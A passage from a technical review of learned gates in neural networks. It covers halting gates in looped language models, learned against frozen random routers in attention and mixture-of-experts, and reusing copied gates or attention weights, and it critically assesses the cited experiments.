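An improvement of 0.05 gives a label of 0.90. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the refitted gate reached about 66% at an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% for the gate from pre-training. Both gates used the same frozen network, so part of the problem here was the gate itself.

That differs from MANO, where refitting didn't help the networks trained with gates. A label of this kind also worked less well on MANO than the ordinary halting loss, and the resulting gates tended to stop later. This may be because $w$ in the formula is still 0.44 when another loop brings no improvement, so the label never gets close to the value that means stop. This explanation assumes that Popescu and colleagues used similar constants.

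They also compared the gate in the released Ouro models with simple stopping rules, on six benchmarks for each of the two model sizes. For each of these 12 cases, they used separate data to choose the best of several rules and its threshold. The simple rule was more accurate in five cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. The gate was more accurate in six cases, and in two of those it also used fewer loops.

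These differences are small and come from single runs. No rule beat the gate's accuracy by more than 0.3 points, while the gate's largest lead was 1.8 points. These results suggest that the gate stops about as well as a simple rule. For the versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning, a simple rule appears in eight of 12 cases in the table of best results, although the number given in the text is seven.

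Zhu and colleagues got a more favourable result for the gate. In their own MMLU comparison, the refitted gate scored higher at every average number of loops than a rule based on changes in the internal state, though only by one or two points in the middle of the range. This doesn't really conflict with the later tests, in which the gate also scored higher on MMLU for the smaller model.

Any two stopping rules that average between three and four loops will also probably get similar scores on MMLU. The smaller model scores 41.2% after one loop, 60.4% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four.

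These tests can't show whether the gate helped or harmed Ouro's training, because every stopping rule runs on the same weights, which were trained with the gate. A simple rule winning all 12 cases would have shown that the gate stops at the wrong times, but even if the gate had won them all, training with it could still have damaged the intermediate states. The tests lack a comparison with an Ouro trained on the same data with fixed loss weights, the counterpart of the MANO network that scored 100%.

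### Changing the gate's loss in new language models

Zhu and colleagues trained smaller models, with 776 million weights each, that differed only in the prior used in the gate's loss, although all of them still had gates. They found that priors favouring early exits left less training signal for the deeper loops, and they chose the uniform prior for Ouro.

In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) examined the loop at which each token stops in Ouro. Nearly all tokens stop after loop 2 or loop 3, depending on the threshold, and most stop at the same loop as the token before them. If the gate responded strongly to difficulty, the stopping loop would vary more from one token to the next.

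They trace this to the KL term, which Ouro's training applies to each token separately. Suppose there are two loops, a uniform prior and two tokens, one easy and one hard. The ideal gate stops the easy token after loop 1 and the hard one after loop 2, both with certainty. Averaged over the two tokens, the exits match the prior. But each token's own distribution is as far from uniform as possible, with a KL of 0.69. The loss therefore pushes the gate to spread every token's exit probability across both loops.

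To test this, Mishra and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on the same 20 billion tokens in the same order. When they applied the KL term to each token, most tokens exited at loop 3 or 4, and at one point in training nearly all of them switched from one of these loops to the other together. When they applied the term to the average over a batch, exits spread over all four loops. In the few texts they inspected, commas and spaces tended to exit early.

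The KL term also affected what the loops compute. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 from the start, the model did all its work in the first loop, and the later loops hardly changed its state. This didn't happen when $\beta$ started small and rose once the model could predict text reasonably well. As in the findings on fading, the timing of a constraint changed which solution the network learned. But every model in the study has a gate, so the study can't show whether having one helps.

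It does seem necessary to train the intermediate loops somewhat for a network to stop early. Mishra and colleagues also tried Nanbeige, a language model with two loops and no provision for early exits. When they stopped it after one loop, its text degenerated and its scores fell to zero. Fixed loss weights would be enough to train that first loop, as they were on MANO.

### Gates that exist only in training

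A halting gate usually stays in the finished network, so researchers have to separate its effect on training from its effect at inference. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) discard their gates when training ends, so this separation is unnecessary.

Their transformer has about 3 million weights and learns from simple children's stories. During training it runs two versions of its computation side by side. One is ordinary. In the other, hard gates switch off all but the $k$ highest-scoring neurons and attention heads, with $k$ between 1 and 8, and a straight-through estimator supplies the gradient. The loss is the sum of the two prediction losses:

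$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}}$$

Both terms train the same weights. The finished model is a standard transformer, so it has no gates to remove after training. Any effect of the gates must be in the other weights, and only a comparison with a network trained without gates can show it. In the earlier notation, that comparison measures $L_{10} - L_{00}$ directly, because both networks run without gates but only one was trained with them.

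The gates made prediction worse. Perplexity rose from 5.73 in the ordinary model to between 6.47 and 6.97 in the eight gated versions, an increase in loss of 0.12 to 0.20. The average size of the weights also went up.

Ferrao and colleagues accepted this drawback because they wanted networks that are easier to interpret. They used an automatic method to delete connections whose removal barely changes the output, then counted the connections left. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name, 79 connections remained in the ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in the gated versions. In one gated version, automatically written descriptions of single neurons also predicted the neurons' behaviour slightly better, scoring 0.46 on average against 0.41.

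The connection counts are weaker evidence than they seem. When each layer set its own gates, the counts for $k$ = 8, 4, 2 and 1 were 36, 30, 54 and 36, so they don't fall steadily as $k$ gets smaller. All eight gated versions have fewer connections than the ordinary model, but there is only one ordinary model to compare them with. The method also used the same deletion threshold for every model, so a model might keep fewer connections just because it is worse at the task.

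The study also doesn't separate the effect of the gates' learned choices from the effect of switching units off. Dropout, a standard training method that switches off random units, also changes what the remaining weights learn. Training a network with random masks of the same size would show how much of the result depends on the gates learning which units to keep.

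## Does a learned gate do better than a random one?

Training a network without its gate removes the gate's extra weights and nonlinearity along with whatever the gate learned. Freezing the gate at its random starting weights removes only what it learned and keeps the architecture the same. If a learned gate does no better than a frozen random one, any benefit from having the gate doesn't come from what it learned.

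A frozen random gate computes its value from the input, so the same input always gets the same value and the other weights can adjust to it. They would have no stable value to adjust to if the gate drew a new one at random on every pass.

The earlier example of an input-dependent gate shows how much this adjustment can matter. With the added constant, that network computes $g(x)\,w\,x + b$ and fits its targets of 2 and 0 exactly when the gate values are 1 and 0, $w = 2$ and $b = 0$. Suppose a random gate gives 0.3 and 0.6 instead. With the trained $w$ and $b$ unchanged, the outputs are 0.6 and −1.2, and the loss is 1.7. If $w$ and $b$ are retrained with the random gate in place, they reach about 2.22 and 1.33, and the loss falls to 0. The learned gate therefore has a lower loss only when the other weights are frozen.

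### Sparse attention in a small transformer

Aquino-Michaels found a similar contrast in the 31-million-weight transformer described earlier. Its gate adds about 393,000 weights and is meant to support sparse attention, in which each position reads from only a few others. The table gives perplexities for soft gates, averaged over three seeds. The same transformer without a gate scores 37.32.

| Rest of the network | Learned gate | Frozen random gate |
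|---|---|---|
| Trained together with the gate for 50,000 steps | 48.73 ± 0.60 | 49.83 ± 0.04 |
| Frozen after ordinary training without a gate | 37.29 ± 0.00 | 46.86 ± 0.10 |

Aquino-Michaels attributes the contrast to co-adaptation and calls this routing absorption. During joint training, the query, key and value weights can adjust to whatever the gate does, which leaves less for a learned gate to improve and keeps changing what it should learn. When the rest of the network is frozen, those weights can't compensate for a random gate, and a learned gate has a fixed target. In that setting, the learned gate made over 99% of its improvement in the first 500 steps.

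The joint-training gap is small enough that it could be chance. A standard t-test on the three seeds gives a p-value of about 0.09.

The large frozen-network gap is weaker evidence of useful learning than it looks. The frozen network had trained without a gate, so a gate that stayed open everywhere would score 37.32. A score of 37.29 therefore shows that the gate learned to stop interfering, which is easier than learning where to attend. The random gate's score is also hard to interpret. If its values were near 0.5, much of the damage would come from roughly halving the output of attention, regardless of which positions the gate weighted most.

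The table's columns show a bigger problem with the explanation that the other weights compensate for a random gate. If they did, a network that trained around one for 50,000 steps should do better than an ordinary network that had one added at the end, but it did worse (49.83 against 46.86). With joint training, the gap between learned and random gates narrowed because the learned gate's result got much worse. Something else seems to have held back both jointly trained networks, perhaps a difference in training settings or slower learning early on.

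Hard masks give better evidence that a gate can learn where to attend, because a gate that must block all but 64 of the 512 positions can't let everything through. Aquino-Michaels froze the ordinary network and trained a gate for 1,000 steps to imitate its attention. The learned mask gave a perplexity of 48.83, compared with 46.00 for a perfect mask that keeps the 64 positions with the most attention. The learned mask made up at least 94% of the gap between a random mask and the perfect one.

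Aquino-Michaels also trained a network with a new random mask on every pass. Its perplexity was 78.19 with the mask removed and 104.43 with a fixed random mask. The weights still adapted to masking, this time to the noise from the changing masks, and attention became flatter.

### Good masks on a co-adapted network

If joint training makes the other weights depend on a particular way of gating, a new gate might fail with those weights even when it picks the right positions. To test this, Aquino-Michaels froze two networks, one trained without a gate and one trained jointly with a soft gate, and trained a new gate on each to predict which 64 positions received the most attention in that network. F1 measures how well each gate's predictions match those positions, with 1 being a perfect match.

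| Frozen network | F1 of the new gate | Perplexity with its hard mask |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a gate | 0.842 | 48.6 |
| Trained jointly with a soft gate | 0.804 | 601.6 |

When both masks keep 64 positions, these F1 scores mean that the gates chose about 54 and 51 of them correctly. Despite this small difference, the perplexities differ by a factor of twelve, so predicting a mask accurately doesn't guarantee that the network will perform well with it.

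Aquino-Michaels acknowledges a confound in this comparison. The co-adapted network had trained with a soft gate, but the test used a hard mask that blocks seven-eighths of the positions, so the kind of gating changed along with the gate. The ordinary network had not trained with a hard mask either, but 90.6% of its attention already falls on the top 64 positions. If the co-adapted network spreads its attention more widely, even a perfect hard mask would ruin its performance.

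Aquino-Michaels also found that removing the soft gate from the jointly trained network, or replacing its scores with noise, had little effect. This suggests that the hard mask caused most of the damage, because a network that works about as well without its gate can't depend heavily on that gate's particular values. Measuring the co-adapted network's perplexity with a perfect hard mask, and again with a newly trained soft gate, would help to settle this.

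### Unfreezing layers in Qwen3-1.7B

The clearest evidence that other weights compensate for a random gate comes from Qwen3-1.7B, a larger language model with 1.7 billion weights and 28 layers. Aquino-Michaels added soft gates to every layer, trained the attention weights in some layers, and froze the rest of the model. Each run lasted 5,000 steps.

| Layers allowed to train | Learned gates | Random gates | Gap |
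|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 31.55 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 12.94 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 11.01 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 6.92 |

The gap shrinks by 78%, entirely because the random gate does better. The learned gate's results barely change. In the small transformer, by contrast, the gap narrowed because the learned gate did worse.

Some of the improvement with random gates must come from the extra training itself. In a separate experiment, training one layer's attention weights without any gate lowered perplexity from 10.85 to 8.70. That is a gain of about 2 points, while the random-gate models improved by 25, so most of their improvement is probably compensation. The separate experiment also makes the learned-gate results look poor. With eight layers to train and gates that could open, perplexity should have fallen well below 10.48, unless the two experiments used different settings.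 Comparison with an ungated model at each step of the sweep would show how much the learned gates were holding training back.

That separate experiment also put a gate on the one trainable layer. Learned and random gates both reached a perplexity of 8.80, slightly worse than the 8.70 without a gate. Aquino-Michaels takes this as further evidence of absorption, but a random gate on one layer of 28 may do little harm even without adaptation. Measuring perplexity with the random gate before the layer adapted would test this.

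The sweep stops at eight layers, where learned gates still have a large advantage, so it can't show that the advantage would disappear if the whole model were trained.

### Routers that never learn

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had compared learned and unlearned gates in mixture-of-experts models several years earlier, in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021). They replaced the router with a fixed lookup table that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert, and compared this model with the Switch Transformer, which has a learned router. The results table gives perplexities on validation text.

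| Text and design | Learned router | Fixed table |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, one layer of 64 experts | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit, one layer of 128 experts | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit, five layers of 16 experts | 23.00 | 23.21 |
| Wikipedia, 16 experts, vocabulary of 8,000 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| Wikipedia, 16 experts, vocabulary of 268,000 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

The fixed table did better in three of these comparisons and worse in two. It evened out the number of tokens each expert received, but a completely random table did nearly as well in the first design, at 23.22. A table based on a token's position in the text scored 25.07, no better than the 24.90 of a model without experts. An expert apparently needs to keep receiving the same kinds of token, but these models did not have to learn which kinds.

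Recent studies use frozen random routers, which are closer to the control in sparse attention. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 small with eight experts per layer and two active per token. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of 76 to 84 million weights with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Perplexities are comparable only within a row.

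| Study | Learned router | Frozen random router | No experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamud and colleagues | 26.7 | 27.0 | 33.6 |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | 33.93 | 35.03 | 34.49 |

In both studies the random router comes within about 3% of the learned one, but the last column shows that the two random routers compare very differently with a model without experts. In Mohamud and colleagues' models, the random router keeps 96% of the improvement over such a model, though part of that improvement comes from extra computation, since two full-sized experts process each token. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's models, the random router does worse than a narrow ordinary network without experts, so the whole advantage over that network depends on learning to route. A gap between learned and random gates is therefore hard to judge without also testing an ungated network.

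Mohamud and colleagues also tested a router that made a new random choice on every pass. It scored 34.6, worse than the model without experts, which again shows that a frozen random gate differs from noise.

Neither study gives a precise estimate of the gap between learned and random routers. When Mohamud and colleagues repeated their experiment with three seeds, the learned router's perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.69, more than twice the 0.3 gap between it and the frozen random router. Ternovtsii and Bilak used a single seed for the random router. They report that its gap of 1.1 is more than four times the learned router's standard deviation across seeds, but the gap falls to about 0.8 when measured from the learned router's three-seed average instead of its best run.

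How researchers train the learned router can also decide the result. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, so researchers usually add a load-balancing term to the loss to spread the tokens out. Without this term, the Switch Transformer in Roller and colleagues' first comparison scored 24.80, barely better than a model without experts. Mohamud and colleagues also left the term out of their main comparison. When they added it to a learned router in a different model, the loss fell from 2.842 to 2.821, so the learned router they compared with the random one would probably have done better with the term.

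### Random weights can still route well

A frozen random router can still send tokens to suitable experts, because it computes its scores from the network's internal state, which earlier layers can learn to change. Mohamud and colleagues removed the router's weights entirely. Their self-routing network uses eight chosen entries of the internal state as the scores for its eight experts. Over three seeds, its average loss was 2.712, against 2.711 for a learned router. After training, the chosen entries separated tokens by expert more clearly than other entries did, so the network had learned to route using its other weights.

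A match between learned and random gates therefore shows only that the gate's own weights didn't need training. To test whether the network as a whole needs to learn its routing, researchers need a gate that the other weights can't influence, such as Roller and colleagues' fixed table. The same limit applies to soft gates in sparse attention, because they also compute their scores from an internal state that training can change.

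Learned routing can be useful even if joint training is a poor way to get it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grouter*, trained a small separate network to imitate the router of a finished model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then froze it and used it to route tokens in new models. With this router, a 550-million-weight model needed 23.3% of the data to match the loss of a model that trained its router jointly. They argue that experts specialise better when the tokens they receive don't keep changing. A fixed random router would also keep assignments stable, so stability alone doesn't explain why a router copied from a trained model would be useful.

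The size of the gain is a reason for caution. In one comparison, the loss was 1.763 with the frozen router and 2.740 with joint training, so perplexity was about 2.7 times as high with joint training. The average gain on six benchmarks was a more modest 2.80 points. Xu and colleagues' router is a transformer encoder that reads the token sequence and captures what they call global context. If that context includes later tokens, the choice of expert could reveal the next token. Roller and colleagues showed how strong such a leak can be by deliberately choosing each expert according to the next token, which lowered perplexity to 1.97. A test that hides later tokens from the router would show how much of the improvement remains without any such leak.

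### Random routers added after training

A random router does more harm once the experts have specialised. Xu and colleagues randomised the router's output at different points in training. Doing so after 1,000 steps did little harm, but doing so later made the loss spike.

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers*, replaced the routers in GPT-OSS-20B after it had been trained. The model's average score on eight benchmarks was 48.8 with the original routers, 45.0 with random routing and 36.1 with a fixed hash. Random routing lowered the average by less than four points, but two of the benchmarks left little or no room for a drop. They are four-choice tests where guessing gives 25, and the original model scored only 29.0 and 19.8. The hash did worst here, although fixed assignments worked well in Roller and colleagues' models, where the experts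 had trained with those assignments. The experts in GPT-OSS-20B had trained with different ones.

Perplexity may reveal damage that such benchmarks miss. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) reports the effect of disabling half the experts in Granite-3B. Choosing which experts to keep by their activation gave a perplexity of 112.63, while three random choices gave between 11,428 and 93,759. The router still chose among the remaining experts, so this isn't a test of a random router, but it shows how heavily a trained model can depend on particular experts being available.

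### Is the gate simply too small?

Aquino-Michaels suggests that learned gates add little in joint training because the rest of the network has far more weights to compensate with. In the small transformer, it has about 80 times as many weights as the gates. This probably overstates the imbalance, since six layers of this width normally hold about 4.7 million weights, and most of the other 26 million would be in the tables that represent words. The ratio is about 12 to 1 if only the layers are counted, and 3 to 1 for the weights that produce queries, keys and values, where most of the adapting is said to happen.

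Routers are much smaller. Mohamud and colleagues' learned routers have about 74,000 weights in a model of 521 million, a ratio of roughly 7,000 to 1, and the gap between learned and random routers was about 1%. The gap was about 2% in the small transformer and 3% in Ternovtsii and Bilak's models, where the ratio is about 50 to 1. This order fits the hypothesis, but the three designs are very different, and two of the gaps could be due to chance.

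The layer-unfreezing experiment also fits this explanation, because random gates did better as more weights became trainable. But each newly trainable layer also put weights where they could correct for a gate directly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of weights from the effect of their position. In the toy network at the start of this section, two ordinary weights were enough to make a gate with two values unnecessary, so ordinary weights don't have to greatly outnumber gate values.

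Ternovtsii and Bilak's results give some indirect support for the idea that a learned router does better than a random one. Enlarging the learned router from 1.57 to 8.38 million weights lowered perplexity from 33.93 to 33.14, while adding 17 million weights to the experts raised it to 34.92. But they didn't test a frozen random router at the larger size, and it might have lowered perplexity just as much.

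Aquino-Michaels varied the gate's size, but only on a frozen Qwen3-1.7B, where no other weights could adapt. Quadrupling the gate's size gave mixed results, and the choice of training loss mattered much more. This experiment doesn't test the hypothesis, which is about joint training.

A direct test would train the same network jointly with gates of several sizes and compare each learned gate with a frozen random gate of the same size, using enough seeds to measure a gap of 1 or 2%. If imbalance is the cause, the gap should widen as the gate grows. A second set of runs could keep the gate small but give it a higher learning rate, or start it from values learned on a frozen network. If the gap widened there as well, the main problem would be that a gate of any size has difficulty learning while the rest of the network changes.

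## What does reusing a trained gate in another network show?

In gate reuse, researchers copy a trained gate's decisions into a new network and train new weights around them. They then compare this network with the original and with one built around random frozen gates.

If copied decisions work better than random ones, they carry information that other weights can use. This doesn't show that the original network needed those decisions or used them the way the new network does. For example, the earlier gate is 1 when $x$ is +1 and 0 when $x$ is −1, in a network that outputs $g\,w\,x + b$. The original targets were 2 for $x = +1$ and 0 for $x = -1$. New weights around the same gate can fit the swapped targets equally well, with $w = -2$ and $b = 2$, but an open gate then lowers the output instead of raising it.

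### ReLU units as gates

The most detailed reuse experiments treat every unit of an ordinary network as a gate. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, write the ReLU function as a product:

$$\text{ReLU}(q) = q \cdot G(q), \qquad G(q) = \begin{cases}1 & q > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weighted sum $q$ is the gated signal and also determines whether the gate opens. The gate is hard and has no gradient of its own, but it still changes during training because the signal's gradient updates the weights that also set the gate.

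A path starts at one input entry, passes through one unit in each hidden layer, and ends at the output. Its strength $s_p$ is the product of the weights along it. Its activity $a_p(x)$ is the product of the gates along it, so it is 1 if every gate is open and 0 if any is closed. In a network without added constants, the output is a sum over paths:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_p x_{(p)}\, a_p(x)\, s_p$$

where $x_{(p)}$ is the input entry at which path $p$ starts.

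Suppose a network has two inputs and three units. Unit A computes ReLU($2x_1 - x_2$), unit B computes ReLU($x_2 - x_1$), and unit C, the output unit, computes ReLU($3A - 2B$).

| Path | Strength | Activity for (2, 1) | Activity for (2, 3) | Activity for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ → A → C | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ → A → C | −1 × 3 = −3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ → B → C | −1 × −2 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
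| $x_2$ → B → C | 1 × −2 = −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | | 9 | 1 | 0 |

For (2, 1), unit B is closed and the paths through A give 6 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 9. For (2, 3), all three gates are open and the four paths add up to 1. For (1, 3), A is closed and C's weighted sum is −4, so no path is active.

Freezing the gates fixes the activities but lets the strengths change. New weights could give almost any output for (2, 1), but they couldn't change the output for (1, 3) because C's gate stays closed. A frozen gate can therefore determine an output by itself.

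Training can't choose each path's strength separately, because paths share weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh's network for MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, has four hidden layers of 128 units each. It therefore has about 210 billion paths to each output but only about 151,000 weights.

They also prove a result about how frozen gates affect what fresh weights learn. If the layers are extremely wide and the fresh weights start out independent of the gates, the network learns as though the similarity of two inputs were proportional to

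$$(x \cdot x')\; n(x, x')$$

where $n$ counts the paths from any one input entry that are active for both inputs. In the example, (2, 1) and (2, 3) share one active path per entry, so their similarity is 7 × 1. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) share none, so their similarity is zero, and training on one doesn't affect the output for the other. Copied gates should therefore help if images of the same class tend to open the same gates. In a network learning to tell 4s from 7s, this measure of similarity came to fit the labels better as training went on.

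### Copied gates against random gates

Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated gates from weights by using pairs of networks with the same shape. One network computes the gates from the input. The other uses those gates in place of its own and produces the output. Its weights always start at random and are then trained. The network that computes the gates can be untrained, an already trained ReLU network, or trained at the same time as the second network, with soft gates so that it gets a gradient.

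The table shows test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. SGD and Adam are training procedures, and the pooled network averages its features over the whole image before classifying it.

| Data, network and training | Random gates, frozen | Copied gates, frozen | Gates trained together with weights | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
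| MNIST, SGD | 95.85 | 97.10 | 97.86 | 97.85 |
| MNIST, Adam | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.22 | 98.14 |
| CIFAR-10, unpooled, SGD | 58.92 | 63.06 | 63.21 | 67.02 |
| CIFAR-10, unpooled, Adam | 64.86 | 71.40 | 69.45 | 72.43 |
| CIFAR-10, pooled, SGD | 67.36 | 78.52 | 74.57 | 78.90 |
| CIFAR-10, pooled, Adam | 67.09 | 79.68 | 77.12 | 80.32 |

Copied gates did better than random ones in every row, by 1.3 to 12.6 points, well above the variation between runs. Each figure is the average of the best test accuracy from each run, which probably slightly overstates the accuracy of all the designs.

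The gates also improved gradually. For the pooled network, Lakshminarayanan and Singh copied the gates after every ten passes through the training data. Gates from the tenth pass gave about 72% accuracy, which rose with each later copy to 79.43% at the sixtieth pass.

### Is almost all the information in the gates?

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that "almost all useful information is stored in the gates". The pooled network fits this conclusion best, since copied gates closed 95 to 97% of the gap between random gates and ordinary training. In the other four rows, copied gates closed 51 to 86% of the gap.

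Even for the pooled network, the experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion. Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, while fresh weights trained around random gates reached 67%, about four-fifths of the ordinary network's advantage over guessing. Those gates had learned nothing, so the information came from the labels used in retraining, which were equally available to the weights around the copied gates. The experiment therefore measures how much copied gates add to retraining, not how much of the original network's knowledge they hold.

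The gates also can't hold information instead of the weights, because the network computes the gates from its weights. Whether a unit in the last hidden layer opens depends on the trained weights in all the layers before it. So to use the copied gates on a new image, researchers have to run the trained network alongside the new one, with every trained weight except those in the trained network's output layer.

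Gates near the output may even carry the trained network's answer. If some units in the last hidden layer open almost only for cats, a network with fresh weights can identify cats after learning little about them. Copying only the early layers' gates would show how much of the result depends on this.

A reverse experiment is also hard to reconcile with the claim. In *Deep Gated Networks*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) froze the weights at random values and trained only the gates, reaching 56% on CIFAR-10. The same design reached 39% when every gate was held open and all the weights were trained, which makes the network linear, and about 71% as an ordinary ReLU network. Evidently, a network with random weights can still learn a lot through its gates. But in the very similar network without pooling, training the weights with random gates gave 65%, so neither the gates nor the weights seem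 to contain almost everything.

### Attention weights in a simpler model

Attention weights aren't usually called gates, but each one multiplies the signal from one position, so researchers can copy and freeze them in the same way. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) responded in *Attention is not not Explanation* by copying and freezing attention weights for use in another model. They reasoned that if the alternative weights were as good as the originals, they should be just as useful to that model.

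The original model was an LSTM that reads a text in both directions and uses attention to average its states across the words. In the experiment, a small network that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM. For every text, this network had to average the words with a fixed set of attention weights, both in training and in testing.

One set came from the original LSTM. Another came from an adversarial LSTM trained to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. The tasks were to identify diabetes and the type of anaemia from hospital records, and to classify the sentiment of sentences (SST) and whole film reviews (IMDb). The table gives F1 scores.

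| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, learns its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, copied from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, copied from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Original LSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |

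On all four tasks, the simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On SST the difference was only 0.007, roughly a dozen of the 1,725 test sentences, and could be chance. The adversarial weights did much worse on three tasks. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's main point, that the original weights aren't arbitrary and tend to pick out words that are informative on their own.

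The adversarial result also shows that a failed reuse reveals little about the network a gate came from. On IMDb, the adversarial LSTM scored 0.905, as good as the original, while the simple network scored only 0.700 with the same attention weights. An LSTM carries information from word to word, so its state at an uninformative word can still summarise the rest of the review, whereas the simple network has only the word itself.

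Success is open to a similar objection. The LSTM sets its attention weights after reading the whole text, so the weights can carry context that the simple network couldn't compute, perhaps including some information about the LSTM's prediction. The test therefore can't show that the heavily weighted words caused the LSTM's predictions.

### Attention in vision transformers

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) used a larger teacher, a transformer that had learned to fill in missing parts of images. They froze it, ran it on each photograph, and applied its attention shares in a new network that learned everything else from scratch. The new network classified 85.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A network trained entirely from scratch scored 83.0%, and the teacher scored 85.7% after they fine-tuned all its weights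 for the task.

In another version, the new network computed its own attention and was trained to match the teacher's. It also scored 85.7%, and combining its predictions with those of the fine-tuned teacher raised accuracy to 86.3%. This helped because the two networks made partly different mistakes. They had learned different features despite similar attention, so a successful transfer doesn't mean the new network works like the old one.

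Transfer can also fail for reasons unrelated to what the teacher learned. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tested 20 teachers from 11 families of models, with three seeds each. Attention from seven families helped a standard new network, but attention from the other four made it worse than one trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 points. Training five times as long didn't reverse this in the two failing families they checked.

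The four failing families have components that the standard network lacks, such as LayerScale, which multiplies each entry of a block's output by a learned constant. When Qin and colleagues added these components, untrained, to the new network, attention from all four families became helpful. The components made training from scratch worse, so they can't explain the improvement by themselves. Anyone who tested only the standard network might have concluded that these teachers' attention held nothing useful.

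### A gating policy supplied in advance

Copied ReLU gates and attention weights can both leak the trained network's answer. A gate avoids this problem if it makes the same decisions whatever the answer is. Kruijne, Bohte and colleagues (2021) tested such a gate in *Flexible Working Memory Through Selective Gating and Attentional Tagging*. Their model of working memory learns from rewards and has two memory blocks. At each step, its gate stores the current input in one of the blocks or ignores it.

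In one task, a simulated agent sees a coloured mark and then a probe on the left or right. After a delay, it must look towards where the probe had been or away from it, depending on the mark's colour. Kruijne and colleagues trained 500 agents that had to learn when to store things, and another 500 whose gates followed a correct policy from the start. That policy matched the one that a trained agent had learned.

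| Gating policy | Median trials to learn the task | Range covering 95% of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | about 15,000 | 6,835 to 56,155 |
| Supplied and fixed | about 5,000 | 2,076 to 20,334 |

This comparison was meant to explain why the gated model learned more slowly than an earlier model without a gate. The agents with the supplied policy learned about as fast as the earlier model, so most of the delay probably came from learning when to store things.

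The policy is the same for all four combinations of colour and position, so the agent can't learn from it where to look. The benefit must come from having the right information in memory. All 500 agents that had to learn the policy also solved the task eventually, so comparing only final accuracy would have shown almost no benefit.

The comparison doesn't show that this policy is special. Storing the colour and the probe in the opposite blocks would presumably work as well, but a policy that never stored the probe would make the task impossible. Testing agents with other fixed policies would show how much the choice of policy matters.

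### What a fair reuse test needs

Random gates are a good control only if they resemble the trained gates in everything except what was learned in training. Drawing gates at random for each training example doesn't work because, as Lakshminarayanan and Singh point out, there is no natural way to produce them for a new example. Gates from an untrained network avoid this problem, but about half of them are open for any input, and trained gates may open more or less often. Some of the benefit of copying trained gates could then come from how many are open. Researchers could adjust the untrained network until its gates open as often as the trained ones. A stricter control would copy gates from a network trained for just as long on shuffled labels.

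The fresh weights also need the same data, number of steps and tuning in every arm. Even then, a copied gate has already had earlier training. In the working-memory comparison, the count of 5,000 trials does not include those the first agent needed to find the policy. Those trials matter for any claim that reuse saves training, but not for testing whether the policy is useful.

Finally, the gate should receive the kind of input it was trained on. Lakshminarayanan and Singh, Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Li and colleagues all left the gate in its original network and copied only its decisions. Moving the gate's weights is riskier because the gate then takes the new network's internal states as input. The gate $\sigma(2x_1 - x_2)$ from the first example gives 0.95 for the input (2, 1). If the new network holds the same two quantities in the opposite order, the gate receives (1, 2) and gives 0.5.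 Training may adjust the fresh weights so that they supply the quantities in the original order. If it doesn't, the failure isn't evidence that the gate had learned nothing useful.

Qin and colleagues describe one of their methods as copying the weights that compute attention, which would expose it to the problem of unfamiliar inputs. But the same four families also failed when the new network was trained to imitate the teacher's attention patterns, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the whole explanation. A direct check is to run both networks on the same examples and compare the gate's values.

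## Do a gate's values show which inputs matter?

Every test so far requires extra training or an intervention on the network. One could instead read a gate's values without either, treating an input as important if its gate is near 1 and unimportant if its gate is near 0. *HealthPrism* (2023), a system for exploring data on children's physical and mental health, uses gates this way. It uses the output of each input's sigmoid gate as that input's importance for one child, then averages over children to get its importance for a group.

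### Rescaling a gate

The size of a gate has no fixed meaning, because the next weight can make up for it. For any positive number $c$,

$$(c\,g)\,\frac{w}{c}\,x = g\,w\,x$$

Suppose a network outputs $g_1w_1x_1 + g_2w_2x_2$, and both inputs are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| | $g_1$ | $w_1$ | $g_2$ | $w_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
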